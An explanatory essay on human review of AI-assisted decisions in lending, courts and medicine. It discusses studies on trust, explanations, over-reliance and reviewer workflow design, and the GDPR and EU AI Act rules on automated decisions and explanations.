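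Automated decisions can be made to seem fairer without adding a human. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* found that people saw less difference in fairness between human and AI judges when the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that were easier to interpret. Henning and Langenbach found a similar effect when refusal letters gave individualised reasons. People may therefore want a human partly because they want a chance to speak and a reason that refers to their own case.

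### Who gets the credit and the blame

When a human and an AI advise someone together, that person has to decide which of them to trust. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, with 157 people who played students planning next semester's courses. A human adviser either spotted or missed an invalid course choice. Some advisers worked alone, some asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, and some had an assistant that monitored the conversation and flagged mistakes automatically.

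Every student ended up with a valid schedule, because the adviser or the AI corrected each mistake in time. Students still had less trust in advisers who had made a mistake than in those who hadn't, and were less willing to use them again. They didn't give the AI matching credit for catching the mistake. Trust in the adviser fell least when the AI monitored automatically and most when the adviser worked alone, but these differences were not statistically significant.

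With about 26 people in each of the six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain in trust for the AI. Participants also had good reason not to trust the AI much more, since one caught mistake is weak evidence of how many it would miss. The evidence that people lost trust in the adviser is stronger, because the loss appeared on several measures. That loss could also give professionals a reason to hide the AI's corrections from their clients, although Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

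In this experiment the AI checked the human, whereas oversight rules usually require a human to check the AI. The results may still apply to a reviewer who signs a decision, because students held the person in front of them responsible for the advice. An applicant who later discovers a mistake may blame the loan officer who approved the refusal, even if the officer had only two minutes to review it and no access to the model.

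For *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, Berger, Håland and Solbjør (2025) interviewed 18 men in Norway, aged 59 to 79, whose diagnosis had involved an AI tool that analyses MRI scans. The men relied on clinicians to explain the tool, justify its use and vouch for it. Their trust came largely from their experience of earlier treatment. One man said he had been very satisfied with a hernia operation, a new knee joint and shoulder treatment at three different institutions.

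The men thought AI could improve diagnosis, but they wanted a human to oversee it and give a second opinion. They worried about who would be accountable for a mistake, and thought AI lacked intuition and couldn't consider the whole patient. They were also more forgiving of human errors than of AI errors.

These men had all agreed to the use of AI in their diagnosis, had low-risk cancer and had volunteered to talk about it, so they were probably more trusting than most patients. They also relied on their clinicians, and we don't know how well those clinicians understood the tool. A doctor can honestly tell a patient that a scan shows a small tumour and that a colleague has confirmed it, without knowing how the software found it. For someone deciding about treatment, that may be more useful than an explanation of how the software works. But its reliability depends on how well the colleague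 checked the result, which the patient can't see.

### Explanations that discourage appeals

Explanations can also make people less inclined to challenge a decision. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third read no explanation.

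On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

These are large changes, but the explanations left people close to neutral, and on average they still leaned towards appealing. The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to people feeling respected. An explanation can convey respect even when the ruling is wrong, so it could dissuade some people who ought to appeal.

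Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases and 200 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 60% of the losers appeal, whether or not they have a good case. A reassuring explanation lowers the rate to 45% for everyone. An informative one helps people see whether the court made a mistake, so 75% of those with a good case appeal and 37.5% of the rest. (All of these figures are invented.)

| | Appeals against wrong rulings | Appeals against right rulings | All appeals |
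|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Reassuring explanation | 90 | 360 | 450 |
| Informative explanation | 150 | 300 | 450 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by a quarter, but the informative one increases the number of people who challenge a wrong ruling by 30, while the reassuring one reduces it by 30. A court that looked only at the total number of appeals, or at a questionnaire on trust, couldn't tell the two explanations apart.

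Fewer appeals are a benefit when they spare people from pursuing hopeless cases. To test whether an explanation does this, researchers would have to give it to people with correct rulings and people with incorrect ones, then compare how many in each group appeal. Participants in the Dublin study only imagined having a case, whereas a real defendant who reads that the AI counted two missed court dates will know if that count is wrong. A general account of how the AI works gives that defendant nothing to dispute, so it is more likely to discourage someone with a good case from appealing.

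Lawmakers generally justify a right to an explanation on the grounds that it helps people contest decisions. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. An explanation that makes people feel respected but gives them no facts to contest would fail that purpose, even if it raised their trust.

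### European rules on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, treats human involvement as a safeguard. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people the right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

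A bank could try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk sign every refusal and saying that a human had decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked the agency how it had scored her. It described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

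The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could refuse to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. The Court did not say how strong the influence must be, but a decision may still fall under Article 22 if a human reviewer nearly always follows the score.

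Courts and the public could therefore disagree about an official who usually relies on the algorithm. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants saw little wrong with this, but under the SCHUFA ruling a court might treat the algorithm's output as the decision.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation.

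If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in access. This gives someone other than the applicant a chance to examine what the explanation is based on. The words "actually used" also require the explanation to be faithful. A bank that invented a plausible reason, or passed on a language model's guess, would not meet that standard.

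Under GDPR, a person whose case gets genuine human review can have less legal right to an explanation than one whose reviewer simply approves the algorithm's output. Article 15 guarantees information about the logic only for decisions covered by Article 22, which applies to solely automated decisions. If a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the applicant may lose the right to have the algorithm explained.

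The EU's AI Act, a separate law on AI systems, addresses this gap in Article 86. The article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so it also applies when a human makes the final choice. These are the systems listed in Annex III, including tools for credit scoring, hiring and school admissions. People who think such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* notes that the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

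Two other articles concern the people who use high-risk systems. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and to supply instructions covering its accuracy and limitations. A bank that buys a scoring model will depend on this information to explain a refusal. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output.

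These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of them, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. Only one of those standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. The table below shows the position in December 2026.

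| Rule | What it provides | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Information about the logic of automated decisions | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on solely automated decisions, with a right to human intervention in some cases | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Information for organisations that use high-risk systems | No: from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
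| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems that people can oversee effectively | No: same dates as Article 13 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanations of decisions based on Annex III systems | Formally yes, but its practical effect is unclear |

The Act's wording alone doesn't settle whether applicants can rely on Article 86 yet, because the Omnibus postponed only some of the rules. The amended Article 113, which sets the Act's start dates, delays Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 86, so that right has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that none of its systems legally counts as high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that lawmakers left Article 86 out of the delay and that Annex III already names credit scoring.

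Some duties under the AI Act began in August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that these include the transparency rules in Article 50, which cover products that talk to users, generate content or assess people's emotions, whether or not the products are high-risk. A chatbot's users can therefore learn that they are dealing with an AI, but Article 50 doesn't entitle people to reasons when they are refused a loan.

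### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm because they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that they can't. The policies then make the use of flawed algorithms look legitimate without fixing the flaws. Governments adopt systems they might otherwise have rejected, and when something goes wrong, agencies and vendors can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

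Working conditions add to the problem. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, observes that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. The experiments on perceived fairness support another part of his argument, that public pressure won't force an agency to provide a better reviewer if people are satisfied with one who barely examines their cases. The advising study suggests that the blame may also fall on the reviewer, who had the least power to change the system.

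The law already requires more than a signature, which partly answers Green. Article 14 requires effective oversight, and under the SCHUFA ruling, it matters how much a score influenced the decision as well as who signed it. But even if a developer gives reviewers an override button and a warning about over-reliance, they may still accept most of the system's mistakes. To know whether the oversight was effective, someone would have to measure how many mistakes the reviewers catch.

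Hermstrüwer and Langenbach defend human involvement on different grounds. They argue that people are more likely to accept and obey decisions made by a procedure they consider fair, so full automation has a drawback even if it is accurate. Governments need public cooperation, and this is a good reason to keep humans in a system that works well. But if the system works badly, adding humans for this reason would lead people to cooperate with decisions they should contest.

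The strongest case for a human reviewer may rest on dignity and discretion rather than error rates. Yurrita and colleagues describe a view among legal scholars that human intervention protects dignity, because data never fully captures a person's life. Public officials also have discretion to take individual circumstances into account. A mother who needs a particular daycare centre because her other child attends a special school next door may have a claim that no one thought to include in the model. An official can listen to her and make an exception, which a more accurate algorithm would not do.

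Green's evidence about poor oversight limits what this argument can justify, though it doesn't refute it. The mother gains nothing from an official who never reads her letter or has no power to depart from the score. The argument therefore supports a right to reach someone with time and authority more than it supports a rule that someone must approve every output.

Green would have the public oversee the institution instead of relying on individual reviewers. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This could stop a bad system before it harmed anyone, whereas a reviewer sees its mistakes one at a time. An agency that won approval would still need someone to hear individual complaints, because even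 a generally good system can miss an applicant's unusual circumstances.

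## How to design the human review step

An organisation that wants a person to check an AI system's output has to decide which cases the person sees, when the AI's advice appears and what information comes with it. It also has to decide how reviewers learn about their mistakes and what it rewards them for. Researchers have tested most of these choices, and the options that help reviewers catch more errors often take more time or annoy them.

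### Which cases to send

Sending every case to a reviewer looks like the safest policy, but reviewers also overturn correct outputs. Suppose a bank's model handles 1,000 loan applications and marks each output as confident or uncertain. The model is right in 96% of the 800 confident cases and 66% of the 200 uncertain ones. A reviewer corrects 40% of the errors they see and wrongly overturns 10% of the correct outputs. (All of these figures are invented.)

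| Cases | Right before review | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 confident | 768 | 13 | 77 | 704 |
| 200 uncertain | 132 | 27 | 13 | 146 |

With no review, the bank gets 900 decisions right. If it reviews everything, it gets 850 right (704 in the confident group and 146 in the uncertain group). If it reviews only the uncertain cases, it gets 914 right (768 and 146). The reviewer is equally skilled in both groups, but the confident group has 24 correct outputs for every error, so the reviewer has many more chances there to overturn a correct output than to fix a wrong one.

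More generally, let a be the model's accuracy in a group of cases, f the share of errors the reviewer fixes and o the share of correct outputs the reviewer overturns. Review helps when f(1 − a) > o·a, which means

a < f / (f + o)

Here the limit is 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%, so the bank should send for review only groups of cases in which the model is right less than 80% of the time. The limit depends heavily on the reviewer: for one who overturned only 1% of correct outputs, it would be about 98%. Reviewing everything would then be the best policy, giving 931 right decisions compared with 926 from reviewing only the uncertain cases. A bank therefore has to measure its reviewers to know which policy suits them.

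*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. In its model, a person who combined the AI's advice perfectly with their own knowledge would always add something. But people may count the same information twice. For example, a loan officer might mark an applicant down for a debt that the AI's score already reflects. Once the AI is good enough, people who make this mistake do worse with its help than the AI does alone.

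Selective review also depends on how well the confidence scores identify likely errors. If the scores contained no information, the 200 cases marked uncertain would be 90% right, like the rest. The reviewer would correct 8 errors but overturn 18 correct outputs, leaving 890 right decisions, compared with 900 without review.

A model's confidence score may not be a reliable way to choose which decisions a person should review. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes a medical model, MedGemma, whose stated confidence stayed high on a set of questions where it was right only 22% of the time, even after training meant to improve its confidence estimates. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) found that a language model's raw probability was poorly suited to choosing a cut-off for review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which discusses public services, points out that producing a confidence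 score does not show that the score helps predict failures.

Better scores help, though they still miss many errors. *Knowing What You Know* (2026) compared two ways of choosing 20% of cases for human review. Choosing by the model's own confidence left unreviewed 36.3% of the outputs that needed correcting, compared with 29.1% when choosing by a separate estimate of whether the model knew the answer. The invented loan example assumes scores of roughly this quality, since 32 of its 100 errors are in the confident group.

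Those 32 applicants would get a wrong decision that nobody checked. They need another way to reach a person, such as a right to ask for a review. In Europe, the unreviewed decisions could also fall under the limits on solely automated decisions. In medicine, confident mistakes can be the most dangerous, so *CURA* (2026) measures "false reassurance", the rate at which a model confidently classes high-risk patients as safe, and compares the number of missed cases with the work saved.

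A bank can set two cut-offs instead of one, as *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) proposes. The system accepts cases above the upper cut-off, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. Moving the cut-offs further apart improves accuracy if reviewers are good, but increases their workload. To set the cut-offs, the bank first needs experts to judge a sample of outputs. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats this as a statistical problem of automating as much as possible while controlling the error rate among answers released without review. It shows that no method can do this reliably without a minimum amount of expert checking.

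Breast screening is a real-world example of sorting scans by the AI's confidence that they are normal or suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on 260,739 examinations read with AI support. The AI marked 59.4% of them as normal and issued a warning, called the "safety net", for scans it rated highly suspicious.

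| | Examinations | Patients recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist accepted a safety-net warning | 1,077 | 541 | 204 |
| Further evaluation despite the AI's "normal" mark | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 |

When radiologists accepted a warning from the AI, 38% of the resulting recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. When screening teams doubted a "normal" result from the AI and looked further, about 1% of the resulting recalls did. Those recalls still found 20 cancers, but they also included almost 1,900 women who did not have cancer. A programme that stopped reviewing the "normal" scans would avoid those recalls but miss those cancers, and no accuracy figure can settle whether that is a good exchange.

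### When to show the advice

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may never form an opinion of their own. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* describes a design that deals with this by sending suspicious and uncertain scans to the radiologist without saying how the AI classified them. The researchers simulated the design using past decisions, so they couldn't test how radiologists would have reacted to seeing the AI's opinion.

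In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several "cognitive forcing" methods, which are meant to make people think before they accept advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and similarity of flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

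Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer. Results for these three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
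| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled how often people chose correctly when the AI's advice was wrong, although people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was right for three-quarters of the meals, the averages imply that people chose correctly on about 72% of those meals when the advice appeared at once and about 67% with the forcing designs. The forcing designs therefore seem to have made people more sceptical of some good advice too.

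Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people liked the most effective designs least. The averages support this only weakly, because the drop in willingness to use the system, from 3.78 to 3.62, was not significant. The correlations are better evidence: the more participants trusted or liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its review screen by asking reviewers which one they prefer could easily pick one that makes them worse at catching errors.

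A direct test of having people answer before they see the AI's prediction had the opposite result. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) reused their earlier task of predicting which Portuguese students would drop out. About half of the 298 participants saw the AI's prediction immediately (a one-step workflow). The rest answered first, then saw the prediction and could change their answer (a two-step workflow). The two-step workflow increased over-reliance, multiplying the odds of ending up with the AI's wrong answer by about 1.6. It also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes instead of 13.8.

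Spillner and colleagues suggest that participants who had already spent time on a case were more open to the advice, though they had expected that people who committed to an answer might stick to it. The workflow also changed how explanations affected reported trust. People who saw explanations reported more trust in the system in the two-step workflow than in the one-step workflow (3.34 out of 5 compared with 3.09), while people without explanations reported slightly less (3.20 compared with 3.25). A bank can't assume that an explanation tested in one workflow will have the same effect in another.

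The experiments' results may differ because the errors were easier to see in some than in others. Someone who had already noticed a large portion of rice could see that it was missing from the AI's list of ingredients. A student's record contains no such obvious sign of an error, and someone who has just struggled with it may welcome a second opinion. The skin-diagnosis experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fit this explanation, because showing the AI's suggestion first made both lay people and doctors less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, and the doctors at least could judge the skin for themselves.

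Asking reviewers for a first answer is therefore most promising when they have the knowledge and evidence to recognise an error. Spillner and colleagues suggest doing this only when the AI's confidence is low. This would also reduce the work, since the bank's reviewer would have to give a first answer in 200 cases instead of 1,000.

### What to show with the advice

Reviewers can check a claim more easily if they can see where it came from. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people, using questions such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta gave yes-or-no answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with a written explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often participants' own final answers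 were correct.

| Shown with the answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what a reviewer needs. But by these figures, adding an explanation to the sources raises accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 8.7 when it is wrong, so average accuracy improves if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. Sources alone would still be better if the reviewers' main job is to catch errors, or if an uncaught error does much more harm than a needless correction.

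The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a source got 37.0% of answers right, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened a source may have been more careful anyway, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which reviewers can't count on when a language model supplies the links.

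Kim and colleagues also noticed that three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People got 30.3% of answers right when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was consistent. The researchers did not control which questions had contradictions, so those three may have been easier. Still, many participants mentioned contradictions as a reason for rejecting an answer, and software that highlights them could help reviewers who read quickly. Developers who edit explanations to read more smoothly might remove contradictions that would have alerted reviewers to a wrong answer.

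The layout of the reasoning matters too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and planted a single error in some of the solutions. Fifty people tried to find the errors. A false alarm is a report of an error in correct reasoning.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Found the planted error |
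|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| The majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

Readers' preferences were again a poor guide to what helped them. The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, produced more than twice as many false alarms as plain text. But each rate seems to rest on only about 25 judgments, so the difference could be as small as five false alarms compared with two. The difference in finding the planted error is much larger and less likely to be due to chance. A plan may make reasoning look organised while separating a mistaken step from the facts that would expose it.

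A mark on a medical image can show a doctor exactly what to check. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (2024), Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues had 125 participants look for bleeding in 50 brain scans. Each participant read every scan in three sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

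*The Lancet Digital Health* published the study in 2026, and *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives further figures from that version. Fifty of the participants were radiologists, and the AI was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. A doctor who would get 80% of scans right alone would get about 88% right with correct, annotated advice. These figures exclude the scans on which the AI was wrong, and they combine the effect of the advice with that of the annotations.

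Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice. This may be partly because an AI that is right 80% of the time gives doctors four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. Most deployed systems are right about that often or more, so an organisation that trains reviewers only to be suspicious could make its decisions worse. The annotations also didn't save significant time, probably because doctors still had to look at the marked areas.

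In the skin-diagnosis experiments, by contrast, doctors did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Non-experts found written explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. A mark on a brain scan may help more than an explanation of a skin photograph because a small bleed can be hard to find, while a skin condition is usually easy to see. Cohen and colleagues found that on visual puzzles, too, probabilities helped people recover from the AI's errors more than written rationales did. A loan officer might therefore benefit more from a link to the payslip or bank statement behind a figure than from a paragraph explaining the figure.

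### Feedback and pay

Reviewers can't learn when to trust a system if they never find out whether it was right. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared feedback on outcomes with explanations in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. Some also saw a chart of the factors that influenced the AI's predictions in general or its prediction for that couple. Some learned the actual outcome after each couple.

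Learning the outcome increased the weight people gave to advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts had smaller, unreliable effects. Although learning the outcome made people trust the advice more, it reduced their errors only slightly in one experiment and had no clear effect on them in the other.

One reason is that feedback pushed people towards extremes. The share of estimates that went past the AI's prediction rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it from 3.2% to 6.6%. People who had followed the AI and then saw it do worse than their own first guess trusted it less on the next couples, and often went against it.

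This is an overreaction to single cases. The AI was right about 79% of the time, so even someone who used it perfectly would see it fail about once in every five couples. Reviewers might learn more from a summary of many cases, for example that 18 of the last 50 outputs they overturned had been correct. Ahn and colleagues did not test such summaries. In lending, the summary would be incomplete, because a bank sees whether approved applicants repay but not whether refused applicants would have.

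Paying people for accuracy can make them more willing to go against bad advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Three of these, with 2,508 people, tested payment. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong.

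Participants in the paid groups earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Each cell in the table gives the rate without payment, then with it.

| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice on request, payment explained once | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
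| AI advice on request, reminder at every question | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| AI advice shown automatically, reminder at every question | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% |

With AI available, payment raised the share of correct answers in all three experiments. When advice was optional, paid participants also asked for it less often. But payment did not undo the damage from the AI. In the first experiment, paid participants with AI got about 17% of questions right and 81% wrong, which would cost them about 38 cents over six questions, while answering "I don't know" every time would have cost them nothing. In that experiment, the only one that measured confidence, people with AI were also at least about twice as confident as people without it, although they were right less often.

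Reviewers need a way to say that they don't know, so that a difficult case can go to a more experienced colleague. Marcoccia and colleagues' results suggest that few will use this option once they have seen an answer from the AI. An organisation could ask reviewers whether they are unsure as part of their first answer, before they see the AI's, though these experiments didn't test this.

Because the AI was almost always wrong, the experiments also can't show how payment affects people's use of good advice. If payment makes people less willing to follow any advice, it would reduce accuracy when the AI is usually right. It is safest to reward reviewers for the accuracy of the final decision, whether they accepted the AI's output or changed it. For a loan officer, that means counting good applicants refused as well as bad loans approved.

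### What to record

Counting how often reviewers overturn the AI can't distinguish useful scepticism from blanket rejection, even though it is the most obvious measure. Suppose the bank sends its 200 uncertain cases to both the reviewer from the earlier example and a second reviewer who picks outputs to overturn at random.

| | Selective reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs overturned, out of 200 | 40 | 40 |
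| Wrong outputs overturned, out of 68 | 27 (40%) | 14 (20%) |
| Correct outputs overturned, out of 132 | 13 (10%) | 26 (20%) |
| Right decisions after review | 146 | 120 |

Both reviewers overturn 20% of outputs, but the first raises the number of correct decisions from 132 to 146, while the second lowers it to 120. A useful sceptical reviewer overturns a much larger share of wrong outputs than of correct ones. If the two shares are similar, the reviewer isn't distinguishing correct outputs from wrong ones, however independent they seem.

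Trust questionnaires won't show this either, since reported trust correlates only weakly with reliance (0.25 in the comparison of workflows by Spillner and colleagues). *Why not both?* (2023) adds that people's confidence in their own answers affects how often they switch and agree, and that ignoring this confidence can badly distort an analysis. An organisation therefore needs several records for each case.

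| Record | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| The AI's output, its confidence and the model version | Whether low-confidence cases really contain more errors, and whether this changes after an update |
| The reviewer's first answer and confidence, before the advice | Whether the reviewer knew the right answer and gave it up |
| What the reviewer saw and opened, and for how long | Whether anyone uses the explanations and sources |
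| The final decision, with a reason for any change | Whether reviewers use facts that the model didn't have |
| The correct answer, for a sample of cases | How often reviewers overturn wrong outputs and correct ones |

Asking reviewers to record a first answer in every case would make them all use the two-step workflow, which takes extra time and may lead to over-reliance. The organisation could instead use this workflow for a random share of cases and compare the results with those from the usual workflow.

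The correct answers are the most expensive record to collect because experts have to assess a random sample of cases without seeing what the AI or the reviewer decided. The sample must include outputs that reviewers accepted and cases that skipped review. If it leaves these out, the organisation will learn about needless corrections but not about the errors it missed. Errors are also rare where the model is confident. At the rates in the loan example, a sample of 200 confident cases would contain only about eight errors, too few to estimate how many a reviewer would catch. To test reviewers on more errors, the organisation could add past cases with known errors to their normal work, as long as those cases can't affect real applicants.
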